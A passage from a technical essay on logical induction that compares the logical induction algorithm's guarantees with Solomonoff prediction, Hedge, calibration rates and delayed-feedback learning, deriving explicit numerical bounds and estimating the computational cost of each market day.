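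Suppose all the traders together have one dollar and one of them starts with $w$ dollars. After a sequence of outcomes, that trader's wealth is $w$ times the probability it gave to the sequence, divided by the probability the market gave. This wealth cannot exceed one dollar, so the market's log loss exceeds the trader's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as extending this idea to events that include every sentence of a formal language.

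### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's predictor is in effect a Bayesian mixture over all computable sources of data, in which a source has a weight of about $2^{-K}$ if its shortest program has $K$ bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that Solomonoff gave a first error bound 14 years after proposing the theory. For data made of zeros and ones, let $\xi_t$ be the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 and $\mu_t$ the true probability. Then

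$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \ \le\ \frac12 \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The bound follows from the log-loss inequality, because the expected extra log loss in a round is at least $2(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2$. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the same argument to derive bounds for several other distance measures. If the source has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the total expected squared error over all time is at most 34.7.

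For a deterministic source, the log-loss inequality also limits the number of mistakes. Each time the predictor assigns less than 90 per cent probability to the next bit, its log loss is more than 0.105. The total log loss is at most 69.3, so this happens at most 657 times, which is close to LIA's limit of 746.

This count of mistakes also doesn't limit how late they can occur. Suppose the sequence of all zeros has a weight of $2^{-20}$. While the predictor sees only zeros, it can give a probability of 90 per cent or more to the next bit being 1 on at most six days, since a seventh would push its probability for the all-zeros sequence below $2^{-20}$. If a sequence's only 1 falls on any other day, however late, the predictor makes a mistake on that day.

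This sequence can still have a short program, because a few symbols can specify a day such as $10^{100}$. A short program can specify a far later day by running another program and printing its single 1 when that program halts. The longest halting times grow faster than any computable function of program length, so no computable function of $K$ bounds the date of the last mistake.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the convergence rapid in a weaker sense. On a computable sequence, the predictor's error on day $t$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of days. The single 1 on day $10^{100}$ is compatible with this, since that is only one day.

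### Computable approximations

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Its defenders point out that computable programs can approximate it, and that changing the language changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, so predictors based on different languages almost surely approach each other as data arrive.

An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that these answers cannot be combined. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor never gives the next bit more than a 50 per cent chance, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. For this sequence the constant $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite, so the log-loss bound guarantees nothing.

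Two approximations can rule out different sequences. If one gives positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to a future in which the two come to disagree maximally, even though they see the same data. More data therefore need not remove the effect of the initial choice of approximation. To avoid this by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would build in an assumption about the world beyond computability, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

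LIA is computable, so it has the same kind of weakness. It always misprices the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$, which are a version of Putnam's sequence.

### A bias bound for LIA

Suppose LIA prices a sentence $\phi_t$ at $p_t$ on day $t$, and the trader learns before day $t+1$ whether it is true. Let $y_t$ be 1 if $\phi_t$ is true and 0 if it is false. The market's cumulative bias is

$$B_T = \sum_{t \le T} (y_t - p_t),$$

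which is positive if the prices have been too low overall.

A trader starts with one dollar and each day buys $\lambda$ shares for every dollar it has, where $\lambda$ is at most 1/2. Its wealth changes by a factor of $1 + \lambda(y_t - p_t)$ a day. For any $x$ between −1/2 and 1/2, $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$, so after $T$ days

$$\ln(\text{wealth}) \ \ge\ \lambda B_T - \lambda^2 T.$$

If the profit cap keeps the trader's wealth below $W$, then

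$$B_T \ \le\ \frac{\ln W}{\lambda} + \lambda T,$$

and with $\lambda = \sqrt{\ln W / T}$ this becomes

$$B_T \le 2\sqrt{T \ln W}.$$

The same algebra appears in *Adaptive Online Learning for Gradient-Based Optimizers* (2019), in a regret bound for Squint, a relative of Hedge.

A trader with a weight of $2^{-100}$ and a budget of one dollar has a cap of $6 \cdot 2^{100}$ dollars, so $\ln W$ is about 71. Over a million days the bias is then at most about 16,850, or 0.017 a day. If the prices average 60 cents, at most 61.7 per cent of the sentences are true. A similar trader that sells shares gives the matching lower limit.

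As with the earlier reinvesting traders, a budget of one dollar is enough because the trader stakes only a fraction of its wealth. Its orders also vary continuously with the prices, so there is no threshold to smooth out.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the horizon, but one program can cover all horizons. It splits its dollar into accounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, opens the $j$th account on day $j$, and uses $\lambda = 2^{-j}$ in it. For a horizon of a million days, the seventh account is close to the best. Starting with only 1/128 of a dollar adds 4.9 to the logarithm, which raises the bound on the average bias only from 0.017 to 0.0175.

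The trader can also bet only on chosen days, using weights between 0 and 1 like those in recurring unbiasedness. If it bets on $n$ days, the weighted bias is at most $2\sqrt{n \ln W}$. This rate is possible because answers arrive daily. Recurring unbiasedness allows answers to arrive arbitrarily late, so it guarantees only that the average bias keeps returning to zero.

### Regret against a rival forecaster

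A different stake turns the profit cap into a regret bound. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a rival polynomial-time forecaster gives to $\phi_t$. For every dollar it has, the trader buys $\frac12(q_t - p_t)$ shares, or sells shares if this number is negative. The difference between the two squared errors on day $t$ is

$$(p_t - y_t)^2 - (q_t - y_t)^2 = 2(q_t - p_t)(y_t - p_t) - (q_t - p_t)^2.$$

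The inequality for $\ln(1+x)$ shows that the logarithm of the trader's wealth grows by at least a quarter of this difference each day. Adding up the days gives

$$\sum_{t \le T} (p_t - y_t)^2 - \sum_{t \le T} (q_t - y_t)^2 \ \le\ 4 \ln W.$$

For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the right-hand side is about 284 at every horizon. A Bayesian mixture that gave the rival the same weight would have a bound of 139, so LIA's guarantee is only about twice as loose.

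The table compares the bounds after a million rounds for an expert or trader with weight $2^{-100}$. The LIA bounds assume daily answers, with rounds counted from the trader's starting day.

| Method | Quantity | Bound | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ | regret | 69,440 | 0.069 |
| Hedge, $\eta$ chosen for this expert | regret | 5,887 | 0.0059 |
| Bayesian mixture | regret in squared error | 139 | 0.00014 |
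| LIA | bias | 16,850 | 0.017 |
| LIA | regret in squared error | 284 | 0.00028 |

These figures assume weights depend on program length. In LIA's own list, a typical 100-bit program has a weight of about $2^{-2^{100}}$, so $\ln W$ is about $9 \cdot 10^{29}$. The bias bound then stays above 1 until about day $3.5 \cdot 10^{30}$, and it is uninformative until then because the average bias can never exceed 1.

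### Rates for calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30 per cent of the events it prices at 30 cents happen. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors, but only in the limit. Online learning has finite-time rates for it. If a forecaster announces the probability $p$ on $n(p)$ rounds and the event happens on $m(p)$ of them, its calibration error is

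$$\sum_p |m(p) - p\, n(p)|.$$

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can make the average error per round tend to zero against any adversary, if the adversary chooses each outcome without seeing the current forecast. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, explain how a proof by Sergiu Hart gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good forecaster for each adversary whose strategy is known. That forecaster calculates the true chance of the next outcome and rounds it to a multiple of $T^{-1/3}$.

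For a million rounds, the forecaster states probabilities in whole percentages. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 0.005, which adds at most 5,000 to the total error. Chance adds about 5,000 more, since each of the 101 possible probabilities might be used on roughly 10,000 rounds, and the number of events that occur on those rounds might differ from the expected number by about 50. The total error is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

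Fair coin tosses show that some error of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable, but stronger lower bounds are hard to prove because a forecaster can cancel earlier errors by making deliberately bad forecasts later. In an example from Qiao and Valiant, the first third of the outcomes are coin tosses, the next third are all ones and the last third are all zeros. A forecaster that knows this pattern predicts 50 per cent throughout the coin tosses. If too few ones came up, it can reach perfect calibration by still predicting 50 per cent during the run of ones, until half of the outcomes given that forecast are ones. If too many came up, it does the same during the zeros.

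Until the error is large, Qiao and Valiant's adversary moves the probability of a 1 in whichever direction makes it harder for the forecaster to cancel past errors. Once the error is large, the adversary repeats a single outcome that can only increase it. This strategy forces an error of order $T^{0.528}$.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$ and gave the first upper bound below $T^{2/3}$, but did not specify how far below. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give an explicit upper bound of $T^{0.662942288}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound corresponds to an error of about 1,800 and the upper bound to about 9,500. The minimax argument behind these upper bounds does not provide an efficient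 forecaster, but Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, constructs one whose error exponent is also below 2/3.

### Smooth calibration

Ordinary calibration error is a poor match for logical induction because it is not continuous in the forecasts. If half the outcomes over $T$ rounds are ones and every forecast is 50 per cent, the error is zero. If each forecast then moves by a different tiny amount, every round gets its own category and the error jumps to about $T/2$. A trader whose orders vary continuously with prices could hardly profit from such a small change.

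*Smooth calibration error* avoids the jump. It is the largest value of

$$\sum_{t \le T} f(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$$

over all functions $f$ with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than the forecast itself. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that the best possible rate is $\sqrt T$, apart from a constant factor. They cite an explicit forecaster, without randomness, whose forecasts over $T$ rounds are always within a total distance of $2\sqrt T + 1$ of a perfectly calibrated sequence. For a million rounds this is 2,001, or 0.002 a forecast.

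Ji and Gu prove that some adversary forces an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T$, which is about 58 for a million rounds. Fair coin tosses would not force this much error, because a forecaster can cancel its accumulated error by shading its forecasts slightly, which adds little error. Their adversary therefore makes ones more likely when there have been more ones than forecast, and less likely when there have been fewer. A forecaster that tries to cancel the error then has to move its forecasts away from the true chances in a pattern that the simple test $f(p) = 1/2 - p$ detects. If the accumulated error still reaches $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary repeats one outcome so that the error cannot shrink.

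The bias bound for LIA covers any single test $f$ that a fast program can calculate, since a trader can buy $\lambda f(p_t)$ shares for every dollar it has. The bound is weaker if it must cover all tests at once. A program can approximate any smooth test to within 0.01 by storing about 166 bits, so a 100-bit trader grows to 266 bits and, with length weights, $\ln W$ rises from 71 to 186. Over a million days, the trading argument then limits the error to about 27,000, and the approximation adds at most 10,000. The resulting bound of 0.037 a day is much weaker than the best forecaster's, though a more careful argument might improve it.

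### Traders, experts and accuracy

Every fast forecaster can be turned into a trader, but many traders are not forecasters. For example, a trader might buy a share of $\phi$ and a share of its negation whenever the two together cost less than a dollar, which is profitable without forecasting $\phi$. Regret bounds for a single stream of questions don't rule out such inconsistencies. Two copies of Hedge with different experts might assign 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain. LIA's cap applies to both kinds of trader. Defensive forecasting, another online learning method, sets each forecast so that a given continuous betting strategy cannot profit, which makes it closer to LIA than Hedge is.

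Feedback can also arrive much later in logical induction than in online learning, where an expert's loss is known at the end of each round. A trader in LIA may wait a very long time for a proof, and such delays weaken the bounds on bias and squared error above.

Good calibration does not imply accuracy. Dagan and colleagues describe a period with rain every day in the first half and none in the second. A forecaster who gives a 100 per cent chance of rain throughout the first half and 0 per cent throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 per cent every day. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a reasoner can cheat by assigning 80 per cent probability to statements it is sure are true, to raise the success rate of its other 80 per cent predictions.

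Low regret has a similar limitation, since it only compares a forecaster with its rivals. If no fast program can predict late digits of π, then a market that prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents has an average squared error that stays at 0.09 on these digits, and no fast rival does better in the long run. If some rival does predict a list of sentences well, with a total squared error of 10, and its trader has weight $2^{-100}$, then LIA's total squared error from the day that trader starts is at most about 294.

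## What late and missing answers do to a rate

Hedge's regret bounds and LIA's bounds on bias and squared error assume that each answer arrives before the next question, but the proof that settles a question can come much later or never. A fixed delay multiplies the bounds by a constant. If delays grow in proportion to the date, the bounds can exceed the worst possible loss, and in some environments no forecaster can make its average regret tend to zero.

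### Fixed delays

Suppose the answer for round $t$ arrives just after round $t+d$. A learner can run $d+1$ separate copies of Hedge and use them in rotation. With $d = 100$, one copy handles rounds 1, 102, 203 and so on. When a copy's turn comes round again, its last answer has arrived, so no copy experiences a delay. Each copy handles $T/(d+1)$ rounds. The total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because one expert for all rounds can't do better than a separate best expert for each copy. This gives a bound of

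$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{2(d+1)}\ln N} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a delay of 100 rounds raises the bound from 186 to about 1,868, or 0.19 a round.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) credits this method to Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, who showed in 2002 that no other method has a better worst case if the copies are optimal. An adversary can repeat every outcome $d+1$ times in a row, so that the learner sees nothing about an outcome until the repeats are over. The learner then effectively plays $T/(d+1)$ rounds, each counting $d+1$ times as much. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) treats the rotation as a standard result.

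Delay affects LIA in the same way. A trader can split its dollar into $d+1$ equal accounts and use them in rotation. The accounts grow on average by a factor of at most $W$, the cap on the trader's wealth, so the logarithms of their growth factors average at most $\ln W$. The bound on bias becomes $2\sqrt{(d+1)\,T\ln W}$, and the bound on regret in squared error becomes $4(d+1)\ln W$. For a trader of weight $2^{-100}$ and a delay of 100 days, the average bias over a million days is at most 0.17 and the regret is at most about 28,700, compared with 0.017 and 284 without delay.

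### Delays that vary or grow

If delays vary, the learner can start a new copy only when all its existing copies are waiting for answers. Joulani and colleagues show that the number of copies is then one more than $G$, the largest number of answers missing at any one time. A copy doesn't know in advance how many rounds it will handle, so it needs the version of Hedge whose regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$. The total regret is then at most

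$$\sqrt{(G+1)\,T\ln N}.$$

Random delays are not much worse than fixed ones. If they are independent with a mean of 100 rounds, the expected value of $G$ over 10,000 rounds is at most about 180. With 1,000 experts, the regret bound is then about 3,540, compared with 2,640 for a constant delay of 100. Joulani and colleagues also find that delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it if the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. In that case, the adversary can't choose to repeat outcomes.

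A question that is never answered keeps one copy waiting forever. If one question in ten is never answered, $G$ is at least $T/10$, and with 1,000 experts the bound never falls below 0.83 per round.

If the answer for day $n$ arrives on day $10n$, nine tenths of the answers are still missing after $T$ days. The bound for 1,000 experts is then about $2.5\,T$, which is more than the maximum possible loss of $T$. Even with two experts, the bound is $0.79\,T$.

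Newer algorithms have the same difficulty. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives a regret rate of $\sqrt{T + d_{\text{tot}}}$, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays, for a learner that doesn't know the delays in advance. If the $n$th answer arrives on day $10n$, the waiting within the first $T$ days adds up to about $0.45\,T^2$, so this rate is also proportional to $T$. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes a learner that handles unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate as answers arrive, but its estimates still include the number of missing answers.

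If the answer to day n's question arrives on day 10n, 100,000 answers have arrived by day one million. A learner that waits for each answer before asking its next question asks on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, and has only six answers by then. This smaller number can be the one that matters, because thousands of answers may depend on a single fact.

### Why average regret need not vanish

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner that sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of computations too large to run, such as whether the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers called the goal of this forerunner of logical induction very weak.

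In the model, an environment generates a random sequence of outcomes $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a sequence of observations. Each observation reveals finitely many outcomes, and some outcomes may never appear. A forecaster predicts $x_n$ from the observations so far, or abstains. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount, and its slope must be bounded. Squared error on probabilities meets both conditions.

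A forecaster is *Bayes-optimal* if its predictions minimise expected loss given the observations so far and, with probability 1, the environment eventually reveals every outcome the forecaster predicts. Such a forecaster can fail to have low regret, even in a simple environment.

The environment tosses a fair coin to set the outcome for the first day, a second coin for the next ten days, a third for the next hundred, and so on. If the outcome for day $n$ is revealed on day $10n$, forecasters make all their predictions about a coin before they learn anything about how it landed. For example, the third coin covers days 12 to 111, and its first answer arrives on day 120.

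The best forecast is always 50 per cent, which has a squared error of 0.25 a day. Suppose one gambler always predicts heads with certainty and another always predicts tails. Seven coins take 1,111,111 days, and the seventh accounts for a million of them. One of the gamblers is right about the seventh coin, so that gambler's total squared error is at most 111,111, while the optimal forecaster's is 277,778.

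No other forecaster can avoid this problem. The coins are fair, so every forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.25 a day. At the end of each coin's run, one of the two gamblers has lost less than 0.1 a day. The expected regret against the better gambler is therefore at least 0.15 a day, however many coins have gone by.

A learner could reduce the gamblers' advantage by giving later days less weight. If it divides the loss on day $n$ by $10n$, all the coins count about equally. But Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that this weighting fails if the $k$th coin covers $10^{10^k}$ days instead. Choosing separate weights for each environment would be little better than telling the learner in advance which forecaster is right.

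### Scoring forecasters on independent days

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on selected days. It picks a day on which the forecasters' predictions differ by more than $1/m$, waits for the answer, and then picks the next such day. The selected days form what the three call an *independent subsequence*. In the coin example with answers on day $10n$, this subsequence contains at most one day for each coin, so a gambler gets no extra credit for a long run.

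EvOp takes the forecasters from a numbered list. Let $L_i(s)$ be the loss of forecaster $i$ on a selected day $s$. Its score is the largest value, over all rivals $j$ and all whole numbers $m \ge 0$, of

$$i - j - m + \sum_{s}\left(L_i(s) - L_j(s) - \frac{\rho\varepsilon}{2m^2}\right),$$

where the sum is zero for $m = 0$. The constant $\rho$ measures how strongly the loss curves and is 2 for squared error, and $\varepsilon$ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. A lower score is better, and each day EvOp copies the available forecaster with the lowest score.

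The last term in the sum gives the forecaster being scored a small advantage in each comparison. For squared error with $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, this advantage is 0.005. If one forecast is optimal and another differs from it by more than 0.1, the other's expected loss is more than 0.01 higher. The advantage is therefore too small to offset the extra loss of a forecaster that keeps disagreeing with an optimal one, and that forecaster's score tends to infinity. But it is large enough to keep the optimal forecaster's score bounded, even though other forecasters occasionally do better by luck.

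Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that, with probability 1, EvOp's loss approaches that of any Bayes-optimal forecaster on its list, on the days when that forecaster makes predictions. They give no guarantee when no forecaster on the list is optimal, and they leave the problem of matching the best forecaster on such a list to future work.

### The convergence bound

To bound the convergence time, they assume that the list $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and that every forecaster makes a prediction every day. They also need two increasing functions. The answer for day $t$ arrives by day $g(t)$, and between days $t$ and $h(t)$ each rival disagrees with the optimal forecaster by more than $1/m$ at least once. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-p$, EvOp agrees with the optimal forecaster on every day from some day $N$ onward, where

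$$N \propto (h \circ g)^{\log p}(1).$$

The exponent means applying $g$ and then $h$ repeatedly, starting from day 1. Since $\log p$ is negative, the formula makes sense only if we read the exponent as a number of repetitions proportional to $\log(1/p)$.

The proof gives an explicit condition. Let $z$ be the optimal forecaster's position in the list and $\kappa$ the steepest slope of the loss, and let

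$$b = \frac{\rho}{\kappa^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\rho(1-\varepsilon)}{8m^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\rho^2(1-\varepsilon)^2}{16m^2\kappa^2}.$$

If $t$ is large enough that

$$\frac{e^{-b(\alpha t - m - 2z + |\mathcal{F}| + 2)}}{(1-e^{-b\rho\varepsilon/2})(1-e^{-b})^2} + \frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,e^{-ct}}{1-e^{-c}} < p,$$

then $N = (h\circ g)^t(1)$ is late enough. The proof seems to contain a small slip. The optimal forecaster has to beat every rival, including the first on the list, so the $|\mathcal{F}|$ in the exponent should be 1. For small $p$ this hardly matters, because the first term shrinks more than twice as fast as the second.

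In the coin example with squared error, $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are both 2. With three forecasters, the optimal one first and the two gamblers after it, and with $m = 3$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $p = 0.01$, the condition requires about 6,950 comparisons. If answers arrive on day $10n$, each comparison multiplies the date by about ten, so the bound guarantees convergence only by about day $10^{6,950}$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 lowers the exponent to about 1,570.

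The proof also bounds the loss before convergence, but only by the largest possible daily loss times the number of days. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". If the outcomes are the outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which never finish, $g$ is infinite and there is no bound.

The results also concern random environments, while mathematical facts are fixed. The theorems carry over to individual sequences that pass every computable test of randomness, but those sequences have no computable patterns to learn. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor did not have a satisfactory definition of randomness relative to limited computing power, which they needed to cover sequences that merely look random to fast forecasters.

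MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced this paper together with *Inductive Coherence*. EvOp learns how often similar claims are true, while the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* learns logical relations between claims, such as which ones exclude each other. MIRI reported that the two methods were hard to combine. Logical inductors later did both, again without a convergence rate.

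### The clusters sequence

The clusters of sentences described earlier are a mathematical counterpart to the repeated coins. The digit of π at position $\mathrm{Ack}(k,k)$ decides every sentence in cluster $k$, where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function.

Suppose the clusters are alternately true and false, starting with a true one, and the market prices every sentence at 50 cents. The average error then crosses zero on day 2,020,202 and next on day 20,202,020. It stays within 0.05 of zero from about day 1.84 million to about day 2.24 million, and does not return to that range until about day 18.4 million.

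A trader could exploit a persistent bias in the prices. Suppose that from some day on, the average underpricing to date is always at least $\varepsilon$. A trader could start after a late day $k$ and buy $1/n$ of a share of each sentence until day $n = 2k/\varepsilon$. The total underpricing by day $n$ is at least $2k$ dollars, and the first $k$ sentences account for at most $k$ of that. The trader's purchases therefore gain at least $\varepsilon/2$ once all the answers arrive, and they cost less than a dollar in total. The trader could repeat this forever and so exploit the market. A seller could do the same if the prices stayed too high.

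The average error therefore can't stay bounded away from zero on one side forever. It also changes by at most about $1/n$ on day $n$, so it can't move from one side to the other without coming close to zero. So zero is a limit point of the average error, which is the recurring unbiasedness property. The argument doesn't show that the average converges to zero, though. On the clusters sequence, the trader gains in some rounds and loses in others, so it doesn't exploit the market.

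Garrabrant and colleagues considered judging the market by its conditional probabilities instead, which would take the answers to earlier sentences into account. But the first $n-1$ sentences have $2^{n-1}$ possible combinations of answers, and small errors in that many conditional probabilities could make the resulting price of the $n$th sentence useless.

*Logical Induction* proves that the individual prices converge to 50 cents if no fast method predicts the digits. As in EvOp, the proof relies on sparse selections of days. A selection gives each day a weight, and it is sparse if, for some function $f$, the total weight between day $n$ and day $f(n)$ stays below a fixed limit for every $n$. The prices converge to 50 cents if half the sentences are true in every such selection that a fast program can make.

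This theorem gives no date either. The earlier limit of 1,741 true-false pairs for LIA applies to a trader that buys at 40 cents once in each cluster. If half the clusters are true and answers arrive on day $10n$, LIA could price these sentences at 40 cents until about day $10^{3,480}$ without exceeding that limit.

### Unbiasedness from feedback

Unbiasedness From Feedback (Theorem 4.3.8 in *Logical Induction*) shows that the average error does converge to zero if one counts only days that are far enough apart. Let $f$ be an increasing function with $f(n) > n$ whose value $f(n)$ a program can compute in time polynomial in $f(n)$. The theorem requires that the weights be positive only on days $f(1), f(2), f(3), \ldots$, and that a program can settle the sentence for day $f(n)$ in time proportional to $f(n+1)$. A fast trader can then learn how each selected sentence turned out before the market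 prices the next one.

If settling the sentence for day $n$ takes $10n$ steps, $f(n) = 10^n$ meets these conditions and selects one day from each cluster after the first. For the actual clusters sequence, the selected days must be much further apart, because computing such remote digits of π takes so long.

The trader in the proof starts with one dollar. On each selected day it buys shares in proportion to its wealth, and on the next selected day it sells them at the market price. By then a fast program can compute the answer, so by provability induction the price is eventually close to the truth. This step introduces an unknown constant, because provability induction gives no bound on when the prices become accurate.

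If the deductive process settles each selected sentence before the next selected day, the trader can wait for the settled value instead of relying on the later price. The earlier argument then limits LIA's total bias over $k$ selected days to $2\sqrt{k\ln W}$. For a trader of weight $2^{-100}$, the bound is uninformative until $k$ exceeds 284, which is about day $10^{284}$ if the selected days are powers of ten. The bound guarantees an average bias below 0.1 only after about 28,400 selected days, or around day $10^{28,400}$.

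### Turning a count into a date

The same reasoning converts LIA's limit of 746 purchases by a reinvesting trader of weight $2^{-100}$ into a date. The trader buys a theorem priced below 90 cents and waits for its proof before buying again. Suppose the proof for day $n$ arrives on day $2n$. If LIA underprices a theorem every day, the trader buys on days 100, 200, 400 and so on. A 747th purchase would fall on day $100\cdot 2^{746}$, so LIA must have priced at least one theorem at 90 cents or more by then. Starting from day 1 instead of day 100 gives day $2^{746}$, or about $3.7\cdot 10^{224}$.

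The table shows how this date depends on the delay, assuming that the trader confirms each proof as soon as it arrives.

| Day on which the proof for day $n$ arrives | Latest day for the first price of 90 cents or more |
|---|---|
| $n+1$ | 846 |
| $n+100$ | 74,700 |
| $2n$ | about $3.7\cdot 10^{226}$ |
| $10n$ | $10^{748}$ |
| $n^2$ | $10^{2^{747}}$ |
| $2^n$ | a tower of 746 twos with 100 at the top |

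These are dates for the first good price, not the last bad one, which can still come at any later time.

Spreading the money over more theorems gives a more useful guarantee than a single good day, though the trader still can't reinvest its profits until proofs arrive. Suppose again that proofs arrive on day $2n$, and that time is divided into periods that run from day $2^j$ to the day before $2^{j+1}$. A trader that bets in every other period has all its answers before it bets again. In each period when it bets, it can spend up to 99 per cent of its wealth in equal daily amounts, buying only on days when the price is below 90 cents.

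If LIA is wrong on at least half the days in a period, the trader's wealth grows by at least 5.5 per cent. If the trader has a weight of $2^{-100}$, this can happen in at most about 1,330 of its periods. A second trader covers the periods in between, so LIA can be wrong on at least half the days in at most about 2,660 periods. LIA must therefore be right on most days of some period that begins before day $2^{2,700}$.

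### Sentences that are never settled

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, no answer ever arrives, so the error in its price is undefined. Counts that rely on proofs don't apply to such a sentence, but LIA's limit on price swings still does.

Some trades also have a known value from the start. Together, a share of $\phi$ and a share of its negation are worth exactly one dollar in every plausible world, even if neither sentence is ever proved. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be any list of sentences that a fast program can write down. On day $n$, a trader buys $2^n$ such pairs for $\phi_n$ if a pair costs less than 90 cents, and gradually fewer as the cost rises to 91 cents. The trader takes no risk, so a budget of one dollar is enough. If its weight is $2^{-100}$, its profit must stay below $6\cdot 2^{100}$ dollars. So from day 106 onward, LIA's prices for $\phi_n$ and its negation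 on day $n$ add up to at least 90 cents.

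## What a day of computation costs

The bounds for LIA so far count days. Two of them take effect on day 106, but that means little until we know how much computation a day takes. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify LIA's running time, since it depends on how one lists the traders and the rational numbers. They expect any logical inductor to have a trade-off between the time needed to compute the prices for day $n$ and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they leave measuring it as an open problem.

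### The work of one day

On day $n$, LIA runs the first $n$ programs on its list, works out what each trader could lose in the worlds still plausible, and searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

Each program has its own polynomial time limit. A program with the limit $n^{100}$ may run for $10^{200}$ steps on day 100. A designer can put such programs late in the list to reduce the computation on early days, but every polynomial limit eventually appears, so the daily computation grows faster than any polynomial.

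TradingFirm uses copies of each trader with different budgets, which adds to the computation. For a trader that buys $2^i$ shares on each day $i$, it needs more than $10^{30}$ copies by day 100.

To apply the budgets, LIA must determine which combinations of truth values are still plausible for the traded sentences. It tests a combination by trying every assignment of true and false to the basic sentences that the deductive process has used. Each test solves a Boolean satisfiability problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

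The price search is slower still. Suppose the combined trader trades in 20 sentences, and MarketMaker tries every price to the nearest cent. There are 101 possible prices for each sentence, so the number of price lists is

$$101^{20} \approx 1.2\cdot 10^{40}.$$

MarketMaker checks each list against up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) worlds. A computer that made $10^{18}$ checks a second would need about $4\cdot 10^{20}$ years to make all the checks.

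MarketMaker can find the trader's best case without checking every world. It allows every combination of true and false, so the best case is the world where everything the trader buys is true and everything it sells is false. Adding up 20 numbers therefore replaces a million checks. This shortcut doesn't work for Budgeter, which has to leave out implausible combinations, and it doesn't reduce the number of price lists.

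Whole-cent prices also soon become too coarse. Suppose the trader never orders more than one share of each sentence, and that moving every price by at most $\delta$ dollars changes each order by at most $\delta$ shares. If every price is within $\delta$ of an exact equilibrium, the trader can gain at most $40\delta$ dollars. Rounding to the nearest cent makes $\delta$ half a cent, which limits the gain to 20 cents. This limit is within MarketMaker's allowance of 25 cents on day 2 but exceeds the allowance of 12.5 cents on day 3.

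By day 20, the allowance is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A grid that is sure to contain an acceptable list then needs about 21 million prices per sentence, or about $10^{146}$ lists. Each additional day multiplies the number of lists by about a million, even if the trader never adds a sentence.

Much of this growth is avoidable. The profit cap only requires that the allowances add up to at most one dollar, so they could be $1/(n(n+1))$ dollars instead of $2^{-n}$. On day 20, this would reduce the grid to about $10^{78}$ lists without changing any trader's cap.

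### A lower limit on the cost of a day

No logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time. Let $\chi_n$ again be a sentence that is true exactly when the market prices it below 50 cents on day $n$. If a program could compute that price in time polynomial in $n$, a trader could run it before trading, then buy one share of $\chi_n$ if the price would be below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise.

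The trader orders a fixed number of shares, so it satisfies the continuity rule. It would then exploit the market in the same way as the earlier trader that read the answers from an altered price list.

The trader can also skip any day on which the program takes too long. So for any polynomial $p$, computing the price of $\chi_n$ takes more than $p(n)$ steps on all but finitely many days. A logical inductor avoids exploitation on these sentences only because traders can't compute its prices fast enough.

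### The difficulty of finding equilibrium prices

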